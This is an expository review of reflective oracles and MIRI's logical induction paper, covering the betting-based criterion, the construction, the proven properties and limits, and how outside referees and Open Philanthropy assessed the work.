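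Foster and Young's theorem concerns games whose payoffs have been shifted randomly by tiny amounts. A rational player in matching pennies randomizes only if heads and tails are exactly equally good, and a random shift almost never leaves them equal. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow shifts by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also chooses outputs for programs that never finish, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two actions tie exactly. Foster and Young's result still holds for the games they had in mind. Computable payoffs form a countable set, which a random real shift would miss with probability one, so anyone who thinks of payoffs as arbitrary real numbers has little reason to consider the problem solved.

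Every player also has to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real people. For example, in the game where Ann and Bob both want to match, one reflective oracle has both playing heads and another has both playing tails. If they consult different oracles, Bob's strategy may not be in Ann's class, and then she is not guaranteed to learn to predict him. Wyeth and colleagues speculate that people with a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle.

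Wyeth and colleagues are more comfortable with an agent that predicts itself, since it is sensible for one agent to use the same oracle for itself and its surroundings. Their example is Self-AIXI, which Hutter and others proposed in 2023. It picks the next action that looks best assuming it will then behave as it predicts, rather than planning a whole future. The 2023 proposal assumed that such an agent belongs to the class of strategies it considers, but did not construct a class for which that is true, as Wyeth and colleagues do.

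A textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt also came out in 2024. Wyeth and colleagues cite it for AIXI and for a way of normalizing Solomonoff's predictor, which does not establish whether the book covers reflective oracles.

### Google's agents that predict themselves

The largest group to take up the oracles works mainly at Google. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that form beliefs about a whole universe, including their own future actions. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates. The agents in the 2015 game theory paper defect in the same game because they consider only what their actions cause.

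The new agents also need a grain of truth, because their universes contain agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues obtain it either by modestly extending the reflective-oracle construction to universes or by using a new oracle. The new oracle answers questions about the predictions of one universal predictor, rather than about any program as a reflective oracle does.

They motivate the new oracle by a drawback of reflective oracles. When a program never finishes, a reflective oracle assigns the leftover probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, which distorts the predictor in ways unrelated to the simplicity of the hypotheses. The new oracle leaves that probability out, but each program must calculate, before making any queries, how many it may make for each bit it outputs, and the agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles have no such limits, and a single one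 can serve agents with different priors.

One author has said that the team drew on Leike's earlier work with the oracles, on Kalai and Lehrer, and on Demski and Garrabrant. The paper by Wyeth and colleagues appeared when the team's work was largely done, and a later version of the team's paper cites it. The team had not known of it, even though Hutter is an author of both papers. This suggests that the 2016 paper had reached people well outside MIRI's forums on its own merits.

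### Learning part of a pattern

In an August 2026 report for the PIBBSS research fellowship, Kusum turned from games back to prediction. In some sequences, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff's ordinary predictor can fail to learn this repetition, because an adversary can choose the odd bits based on the predictor's forecasts.

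The reflective predictor does learn it. Kusum's proof uses a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the reflective predictor's own forecasts on odd bits, so the two never differ there. A program with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the predictor already considers this hypothesis. On even bits, the predictor's total loss stays below a bound that depends on the length of the rule's description. If the description and a fixed constant come to 100 bits, the predictor's forecasts differ from the rule by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, however long the sequence runs.

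The argument also covers rules that give only probabilities, or ranges of probabilities, for some bits. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had asked whether their normalized version of the ordinary predictor could learn probabilistic rules. Kusum answers this only for the reflective version, and the original question is still open.

Kusum also built a predictor whose forecasts are enough to reconstruct every hypothesis in the class. It stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. No sequence begins with more than one of these, so the stored information changes at most one forecast along any sequence and reduces accuracy only slightly.

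### Who took up the oracles, and who has not responded

All four later works use reflective oracles in the strict sense, since each adopts the definition and proves or sketches something with it.

| Work | Form | What it takes | Links to the original authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* | Forum post | The definition, with a time limit added | From the same forum community |
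| Wyeth and colleagues | Preprint | The whole construction, extended and corrected | Leike and Taylor are co-authors |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Preprint | One of two routes to a grain of truth | None of the 13 authors wrote the 2015 or 2016 papers, but Hutter is also an author of the correction |
| Kusum | Fellowship report on arXiv | The reflective predictor | New author, with Wyeth as a mentor |

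Judged by authors' names alone, Kusum would count as an outsider, although one of the field's most active researchers supervised the project. The Google paper is the best evidence of independent interest, but it is also closely linked to the field through Hutter. He devised AIXI, which reflective oracles were partly meant to repair, so he had more reason than most to care about them.

Nachbar, Foster, Young and others who work on learning in games are well placed to judge whether the oracle class escapes the impossibility theorems. A single arXiv search for work on Kalai and Lehrer's theorem found no game theorist discussing reflective oracles. Nobody has yet searched economics journals or the computability theory literature for responses, so some may exist there.

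## Logical induction and its path from preprint to conference

An agent with a reflective oracle still has unlimited time to compute, so it is never unsure what an ordinary program will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) deals with reasoners who are. It describes someone who knows exactly which program a computer runs but may be unable to predict its output. They may not have seen the coin toss that decided the input, or they may know the input but not have worked out the answer, for example whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Bayes's rule covers how to update on seeing the coin, but only more thinking can settle the question about the digit, and standard probability theory has no rule for that.

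Earlier proposals let a reasoner ignore a logical relationship until somebody proved it. They left open what probability to assign while the reasoner only suspected that the relationship held. Garrabrant and colleagues answered this question with a test based on betting.

### The criterion

"Logical Induction" treats every mathematical sentence φ as a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the price at which it must buy or sell shares in φ that day. A *market* is the whole sequence of daily price lists, which a program must be able to compute.

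A *deductive process* gives the reasoner a finite list of proven sentences each day, and each list includes everything on the previous day's list. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

A *trader* is a program that places an order each day to buy or sell shares in finitely many sentences. It must compute its order for day n in time polynomial in n. The order is a formula that may use all prices up to and including that day's, and its allowed operations ensure that the number of shares varies continuously with the prices. For example, φ and "not not φ" always have the same truth value, so a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one in proportion to the gap between their prices.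 If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 46 cents, the trader buys 0.06 shares of φ and sells 0.06 shares of the other, for a guaranteed profit of about a third of a cent.

A trader's bets have to vary continuously with prices because a sentence can refer to its own price. Gödel's methods allow a sentence that means "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today". A trader that could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above would always be right, and no price would stop it from trading. The contrary program in the theory of reflective oracles raises the same problem. If a trader's bets vary continuously, and it buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, it must do neither at some price in between.

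Garrabrant and colleagues call a way of marking every sentence true or false a plausible world for a given day if it fits the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and marks as true every sentence proven so far. In each plausible world, a trader's net worth is its cash, plus $1 for every share it holds in a true sentence, minus $1 for every such share it has sold. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

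Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader can be down at most $9.50, the cost of its first 19 shares. From then on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can exploit a market even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, its shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, although the trader will never learn which sentence pays.

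A market meets the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no trader of this kind exploits it. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a logical inductor.

The idea comes from an old defence of probability theory by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who showed that someone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, called a Dutch book. The original argument sets too strict a standard, because a bookie who knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can always build a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only bookies who work in polynomial time, and they let the reasoner lose money as long as no bookie can win without limit.

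### Betting on the digits of π

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of sentences claiming that a particular late digit of π is a 7. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader could compute it on day n. The example therefore uses digit number Ack(n, n), which keeps the sentences short. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is too long to write out.

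If the reasoner's price for these sentences stays at 14 cents, a trader that sells one share in each of 1,000 of them collects $140. About one digit in ten should be a 7, so the trader pays out about $100 and keeps about $40. If the price stays at 6 cents, the trader can buy 1,000 shares for $60 and collect about $100.

Selling all the shares at once is risky, however. Until the deductive process settles some of these digits, there is a plausible world in which all 1,000 are 7s and the trader is down $860. If it kept selling before the earlier sentences were settled, its possible losses would have no limit, and it would not count as exploiting the market. It can avoid this by selling one share at a time and waiting until that digit is known before selling the next, so that it has at most 86 cents at risk on the open bet. If a tenth of the digits are 7s in the long run, its profit eventually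 grows by about 4 cents a sale, and it loses only a finite amount in any early run of bad luck.

The trader must also vary its sales continuously with the price, so it can't jump from selling nothing to selling a whole share at a fixed threshold. It could sell nothing at 12 cents or less, a whole share at 13 cents or more, and a fraction in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the general result for any sequence of sentences that a program can write down quickly and the axioms can eventually settle. Such a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences tends to p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient strategy could select, even a strategy that looks at the market prices. Then P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth sentence on day n, tends to p. For the digits of π this gives 10%, provided that the Ackermann digits are hard to predict, which Garrabrant and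 colleagues assume but do not prove. The price of each sentence still moves to $0 or $1 once the reasoner can work out the digit.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so it isn't obvious that any market can withstand all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues combine the traders into one, called a trading firm, and set prices it cannot beat.

The firm works from a numbered list of traders and starts running trader k on day k. It gives each trader a budget and scales back any order that could lose more than the budget in some plausible world. Without budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. Since nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, the firm runs copies of every trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), and these weights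 shrink fast enough that the whole firm can never lose more than $2.

Suppose that trader 3 exploits the market and, from the day the firm starts running it, never risks losing $5 or more. The copy with a $5 budget then trades exactly as trader 3 does, and the firm receives 1/256 of that copy's gains. A 256th of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, and the other copies lose at most $2 in total, so the firm exploits the market too. So it is enough to find prices that prevent the firm from exploiting the market.

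On any day the firm trades in finitely many sentences. Given a guess at their prices, we can adjust each price by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeping the result between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. The proof doesn't need Kakutani's theorem, which the proof for reflective oracles did.

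At the fixed point, the firm buys a sentence only if its price is $1, since otherwise the price would rise. It sells only if the price is $0. Neither trade can make a profit, because a sentence is worth at least $0 and at most $1.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't give the location of the fixed point, but a program can try finer and finer fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's total gain over all days is then at most $1, so the firm never exploits the market, and neither does any trader in the firm.

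### What follows from the criterion

Philosophers and mathematicians had proposed many properties that a reasoner uncertain about mathematics should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of them. They designed the algorithm to satisfy only two, being computable and being impossible to exploit in practice, and proved that ten others follow. They typically proved a property by describing a trader that would exploit any market without it.

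The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept moving below 40 cents and back above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents each time. Simply updating a computable guess as proofs come in does not achieve convergence.

The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution. Every theorem gets probability 1, every sentence the axioms refute gets 0, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add up. A sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between 0 and 1. Its price can't fall to 0 because a trader with $1 could exploit the fall by spending 50 cents on one share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25, and so on. Some plausible world always makes the sentence true, so the trader's possible gains would be unlimited, while its possible loss would be at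 most $1.

The limiting prices can also be used to predict sequences of bits. If the language contains symbols that the axioms don't mention, one for each bit, the limiting prices give every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it.

Garrabrant and colleagues put most weight on what a logical inductor learns before the proofs arrive, because coherence in the limit is not enough by itself. A reasoner that assigns probability 0 to every sentence and changes it to 1 when it sees a proof also ends up certain of all the theorems. Abram Demski had also published an algorithm in 2012 that is coherent in the limit.

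Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, whose proofs may be extremely long. Then P_n(φ_n), the probability the reasoner gives the nth theorem on day n, tends to 1. For example, imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write, but proving it may mean running the program for far more than n days. The probability the reasoner gives the nth sentence on day n still tends to 1. If it didn't, a trader could repeatedly buy a sentence at a discount, wait for the program to finish and collect $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven claims after checking enough of them.

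The reasoner also learns how sentences are related. It may not know whether the program's output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, but its probabilities for the three possibilities will add up to nearly 1. If a program runs forever but the axioms don't prove it, the reasoner never becomes certain of it. Still, for any computable function f, the probability it gives on day n to the program halting within f(n) steps tends to 0.

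About 80% of the sentences that the reasoner prices near 80% are true in the long run, provided that this fraction converges. Without that condition, a sensible reasoner can look badly calibrated. Suppose there are groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences, and each group is entirely true or entirely false, depending on its own unpredictable digit of π. The reasoner gives each sentence 50%, but if the last group comes out true, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences are true.

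A logical inductor can assign probabilities to sentences about its own prices. For the paradoxical sentence "on day n, this sentence costs less than 80 cents", the price on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows. Each day's price is so slightly above or below 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which.

The reasoner also learns that its current probabilities should equal the ones it expects to have later, so it never expects to revise a belief in a known direction. Very roughly, it satisfies

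P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

If a logical inductor learns that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it gives φ at least about 95% now. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that switches on gradually. With a sharp condition the result would be false, because of sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, the sentence is false, and the inductor should treat it as false now, despite the probability it will give it later.

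On day n, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic gives a probability near 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof shorter than f(n) symbols, however fast the computable function f grows. Its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, stays below 1 because the axioms can't prove their own consistency.

### The limits its authors admit

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Most of their theorems describe what happens eventually, without specifying when. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to 0. The criterion by itself therefore guarantees nothing about any particular day, or about the first million days.

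A logical inductor's early beliefs can be quite bad. If it hasn't yet learned how "and" works, it might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent. The usual formula would then give φ a probability of 1,200% given ψ, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 100%. Their own algorithm does better than the criterion requires, but they say its convergence bounds are poor too.

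The logical induction algorithm would also take an enormous amount of time to run. It has to simulate a growing list of traders, search for prices by trial and error, and set budgets based on the worst loss across all plausible worlds. With 100 unsettled sentences, there can be 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of true and false to check. A stricter limit on the traders' running time would give a faster algorithm that detects fewer patterns.

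The logical induction algorithm spreads its effort over all sentences in a fixed way, so a person who needs to know whether a particular program has a bug can't direct it to that question. Garrabrant and colleagues list the ability to focus on chosen questions, along with efficiency, among the properties it lacks.

Another property on their list comes from the philosopher Haim Gaifman, who proposed in 1964 that a reasoner should become certain of a general claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", as it checks all the cases. No computable method can do that and also be coherent in the limit. They leave open whether a logical inductor has the last two properties, which are giving sensible answers about what would follow from a false mathematical statement and giving a new theory credit for explaining facts that were already known.

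In MIRI's blog post *New paper*, Nate Soares announced logical induction and compared it to Solomonoff's predictor, which is uncomputable but led to practical techniques that combine many predictors. He hoped that logical induction, though itself impractical to use, would lead to similar techniques for handling uncertainty about mathematics, but the post offers none.

### From draft to conference paper

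In April 2016, MIRI researchers handled recognising patterns in what is provable and recognising statistical patterns in separate papers. Garrabrant developed logical induction while trying to combine the two abilities. According to MIRI, the simple algorithms for one seemed incompatible with those for the other.

The earliest dated version is an abridged draft by Garrabrant and colleagues from 6 August 2016. It already has the market, the traders and the rule about continuous betting, but it describes deduction as a shrinking set of plausible worlds, whereas the long version uses a growing list of proven sentences. It also includes an instruction to email MIRI to get the long version on its release.

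MIRI released the long paper and an abridgement in September 2016, and put the long paper on arXiv. The main text ends on page 73, and the appendices, which contain most of the proofs, start on page 79 and run past page 120. Soares warned that a paper this long probably still contained bugs, and gave an address for corrections. He also said that MIRI's own copy would generally be more up to date than the one on arXiv, so anyone checking a proof or citing a theorem by number had to say which copy they were using.

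The paper by Garrabrant and colleagues has five versions on arXiv, the last from December 2020, and its main category there is artificial intelligence. On its page for the paper, MIRI calls it a preprint and links to the full text, the abridgement and the arXiv copy.

The refereed version, a 15-page paper, came out in July 2017 at TARK, a conference on theoretical aspects of rationality and knowledge, held that year in Liverpool. The audience was a good fit, since TARK brings together computer scientists, logicians, philosophers and economists, and logical omniscience is one of its standard problems. The proceedings are free to read.

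The long paper's abstract begins with the algorithm, and the conference paper's begins with the criterion. This reflects what the shorter paper has room for:

| Subject | Long preprint | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | Full definitions and examples | Kept |
| The algorithm | Built in full from its parts | Refers to the preprint |
| Learning from theorems and halting programs | Included | Kept, with fewer theorems |
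| Pseudorandom sequences and related sentences | Several theorems | Not among its theorems on timely learning |
| Self-knowledge and self-trust | Included | Kept, in slightly weaker forms |
| Proofs | Sketches, selected proofs and long appendices | Short sketches at most |

The weaker forms restrict the thresholds in the theorems about self-knowledge and self-trust. In the preprint, a threshold such as "above 70%" may change from day to day with the market's prices. In the conference paper, a program must be able to compute the thresholds efficiently without seeing the prices.

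The conference paper explains self-trust better in one respect. It gives the example of a reasoner that puts φ at 50% and is sure that its later self will believe φ if φ is false and reject it if φ is true. That reasoner expects its later probability to be 50% on average, but it doesn't trust its later self at all. Expecting no change on average is therefore not enough for self-trust, which needs a separate theorem.

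TARK's referees could judge whether the criterion was sensible and whether the sketched arguments looked right, but the construction that shows a logical inductor exists, on which everything else depends, was in the preprint. The work on reflective oracles is split between a conference paper and a preprint in the same way.

In October 2016, a reader asked whether the paper would appear in a journal or at a conference. A MIRI staff member answered that it was being submitted to journals and that MIRI would announce any change in its status in its newsletter and on its blog. A search found no journal version.

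## How mathematicians, logicians and reviewers responded to logical induction

Outside specialists reviewed MIRI's work on logical uncertainty in 2016, before Garrabrant and colleagues had written up logical induction. Open Philanthropy, a project run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, commissioned the reviews while deciding whether to fund MIRI. Its staff found the research hard to judge, partly because it often fell outside any academic subfield.

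### How Open Philanthropy set up the review

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy explains in its account of the grant that it asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to learn whether another hire would contribute much. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its advisors, might have worked on with MIRI.

Four technical advisors took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student acted as external reviewers, one for the paper on theorem proving and two for each of the others. (That adds up to seven, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain what the eighth did.)

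Logical induction was the fifth result, and no external reviewer saw it. MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it and wrote internal reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's whole agenda.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, printed the forecasts he had sent Open Philanthropy before the reviews came in.

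| Result | State at the time | External reviewers | Soares's odds of a "good" external review | External reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving (Fallenstein and Kumar) | Conference paper | 1 | 10% | Impressed |
| Optimal predictors (Vadim Kosoy) | Unpublished draft | 2 | 25% | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | Preprint | 2 | 20% | Sound, but of doubtful use |
| Asymptotic convergence | Preprint | 2 | 8% | Doubts about the proofs and the point |
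| Logical induction | Not written up | 0 | None given | None |

Soares had counted the two preprints as a single result. His fifth choice was the solution to the grain of truth problem, which he gave a more than 40% chance of a good external review. Open Philanthropy left that paper out because it didn't meet their other criteria, so the reviewers didn't see the MIRI work that Soares thought most likely to impress them.

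### The two precursor papers

Abram Demski's 2012 algorithm ends up with coherent probabilities, but until it finds a proof it can give a theorem any probability at all. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, proposed a stricter standard. They considered a program M that gives a better and better estimate M_n(φ) of the probability of a sentence φ as n grows. They called a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n. M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

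- Its estimate for a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence in a quickly computable sequence provably implies the next, M_n(φ_n) settles on a limit.
- Take three quickly computable sequences where, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true. Then the three estimates at stage n tend to add up to 1.

The third condition is the most important. Let the φ_n be theorems, and let every ψ_n and χ_n be the same contradiction. Exactly one of the three is then true for each n, and the estimates for the contradiction shrink to 0, so M_n(φ_n) must tend to 1, even if the proofs of the φ_n are far too long for anyone to have found by stage n.

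Garrabrant and colleagues showed that such a program exists by modifying Demski's algorithm. The modified algorithm picks random programs, treats their output as claims about which sentences are true, and keeps the claims that are consistent with those it has already accepted.

Inductive coherence concerns logical relationships, and it doesn't require a reasoner to learn that about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s. The second paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, dealt with frequencies. Its learner predicts the results of computations and can draw on a list of forecasters. It gets the results of longer computations later, with no limit on the delay.

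Such a learner normally aims for low regret, meaning a total loss close to that of the best forecaster in hindsight. This can be impossible when there is no limit on how long results are delayed. Suppose results come in batches, each ten times as long as all the earlier batches combined. One toss of a fair coin decides every result in a batch, and the learner sees the results only when the batch ends. After a batch of 1s, the forecaster that always predicts 1 has by far the best record. A learner that relies on past records will then bet heavily on 1 throughout the next batch, although that batch is equally likely to be all 0s.

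Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor therefore aimed instead for predictions that converge to those of a Bayes-optimal forecaster, one whose expected loss at each step is as low as the observations so far allow. Their algorithm, EvOp, achieves this if the list includes such a forecaster.

### What the referees objected to

The reviews appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The first referee of "Inductive Coherence", who worked on decision-making under computational limits, thought the theorems seemed correct but didn't see why anyone should want these properties. The referee found nothing in the paper to show that real decision makers have them or would benefit from them. The referee had much the same reaction to two or three other MIRI papers after a quick look, and wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have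 no real computer science sensibilities."

Another problem was the algorithm's running time, which is double-exponential in n. If that means 2^(2^n) steps, stage 10 alone takes about 10^308. The second referee made a similar complaint about any method that goes through all possible proofs. The referee also asked for natural examples where this algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier ones don't.

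The first referee also asked what someone who must decide soon can do with an early estimate, and suspected that no program can tell how close an estimate is to its limit. The referee was right for accuracies finer than one half. Suppose a program could tell whether M_n(φ) is within ¼ of its limit. For any sentence φ, we could then wait until the estimate is that close, then answer "true" if it is above ½ and "false" otherwise. Theorems have a limit of 1 and refutable sentences a limit of 0, so this would separate every theorem from every refutable sentence. Logicians have long known that no program can do that for Peano arithmetic.

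The same argument applies to logical induction, whose limiting prices are also 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences. Logical induction does better on the referee's first complaint, because a single criterion about betting implies a long list of properties, so nobody has to choose them one by one. It does no better on running time or early estimates.

Soares took up only the closing remarks of the first referee's review, but he did answer the second referee on running time. He wrote that MIRI was starting from uncomputable ideals such as Solomonoff induction and working inwards, so from his perspective "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", and that was progress. His answer is reasonable if the aim is to define good reasoning, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a practical method.

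An internal reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" objected on safety grounds, arguing that a system that misses some patterns can be perfectly safe if it is suitably unsure. An inductively coherent system, the reviewer noted, may be certain of something false today as long as it eventually corrects itself. The reviewer preferred work like double Q-learning. It corrects a bias in Q-learning, a popular trial-and-error training method, that makes systems overestimate how well they will do. Soares agreed that such work was worth doing, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

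The paper on delays got the harshest reviews. One referee thought the impossibility result trivial, though new, and said the validity of the main theorem "cannot be established" from the proof given. The review lists three main faults in a central lemma:

- The proof tests forecasters on a selected series of cases, and the length of that series depends on later results. Knowing that the series reached its tenth case therefore reveals something about the future, and the errors may no longer average out to zero as the proof requires.
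- The proof uses a bound that holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, but its own threshold is random. A bound on the chance that a random walk passes M fails if we choose M after seeing where the walk ended.
- The proof assumes without argument that a certain sequence is a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the present one.

The referee expected that considerable effort could repair the proof. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor posted a note on the first and third faults, and the group also added it to the preprint. Soares's reply doesn't mention the random threshold, although the referee had suggested a way to fix it. He had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called this result incorrect.

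The same referee thought it was nearly self-defeating to answer a question about limited computation with an algorithm that has no such limits. The referee also asked why the paper hadn't tried the standard method of weighting forecasters by their past performance. Soares replied that this method fails on the batches of coin tosses. He seems to be right, since each new batch outweighs everything before it. The second referee thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares called that review quite good and agreed with nearly all of it.

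### The paper the referees liked

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote about a program that may replace itself with a new version that comes with a proof of its safety. To accept the proof, the program has to trust a proof checker like its own, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL, a logic in which computers can check proofs. They assumed that n nested inaccessible cardinals exist, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. If a copy of HOL inside HOL proves a statement using n of these sets, the statement is true provided that n + 1 of them exist. A program could then approve a chain of n successors, each relying on one fewer of these sets than the one before. Their software produces the required proofs automatically.

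The external referee knew of no earlier system that supported such a tower of any chosen height in a general-purpose logic, and estimated that about 20 people in the world could start on such a project immediately. The referee found the paper exceptionally well written, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on a self-updating program and apparently had not yet built a checker that runs inside HOL.

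Both internal reviewers doubted that the work mattered for safety, because they expected advanced AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb rather than by proof. One of them thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. It was well received for its technical skill on a problem that specialists in theorem proving already recognised.

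### The verdict and MIRI's reply

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda and, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. Its advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They compared all the reviewed work to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years.

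Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave several reasons for funding MIRI at all: few people were qualified to judge the work, MIRI had described the problem of giving machines the right goals before almost anyone else, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about the work.

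MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Its main defence was that the two preprints had led directly to logical induction, a stronger result that the external reviewers hadn't seen. Soares had never claimed much for either preprint alone. He was more interested in the discovery that their simple methods didn't fit together, which was the starting point for logical induction. The record supports him on this, although referees who each read only one of the papers could hardly have noticed the mismatch.

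MIRI had also predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in comments that Soares printed, expected the useful ideas in AI safety to be so simple at their core that any reviewer would think they could have found them. If that is right, a lukewarm review is weak evidence against MIRI. But the same reasoning would apply equally to work that really was trivial, so it could not help a funder judge MIRI's work.

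In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but said that the researcher was interested in AI safety and that the field generally regarded them as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. It had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in the area and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

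Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research after hearing its advisors' opinions, but it had become more confident that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* quotes the whole passage, including the doubts, and adds that the money depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. The grant is evidence that one respected specialist admired logical induction, but it doesn't show how many others would have. The reviewer's interest in AI safety also makes them a less detached judge than the professors of 2016.

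### Mathematicians discuss the paper

On 19 September 2016, Qiaochu Yuan introduced the full paper in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics, physics and philosophy. Yuan pointed out that mathematicians already assign probabilities informally to statements they have not proved. Before testing a large number N for divisors, they put the chance that it is prime at about 1/ln N, or roughly one in 230 for a number near 10^100. He hoped that logical induction might eventually explain the role of probabilistic arguments like the one John Conway and Kent Boklan gave that no Fermat primes remain to be found.

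David Corfield, a philosopher who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, was less satisfied. He was most interested in what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture, and thought it was usually analogy. For example, Leonhard Euler factored (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial, long before a theorem justified this. Experts came to believe the Poincaré conjecture after William Thurston placed it inside a broader conjecture and found evidence for that one, although none of his work bore directly on Poincaré's. Corfield noted that the paper promises little on directing an algorithm towards a chosen claim.

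He also gave an example of learning from a fact one already knows. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring but didn't know that your formula agreed with it. If you think there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

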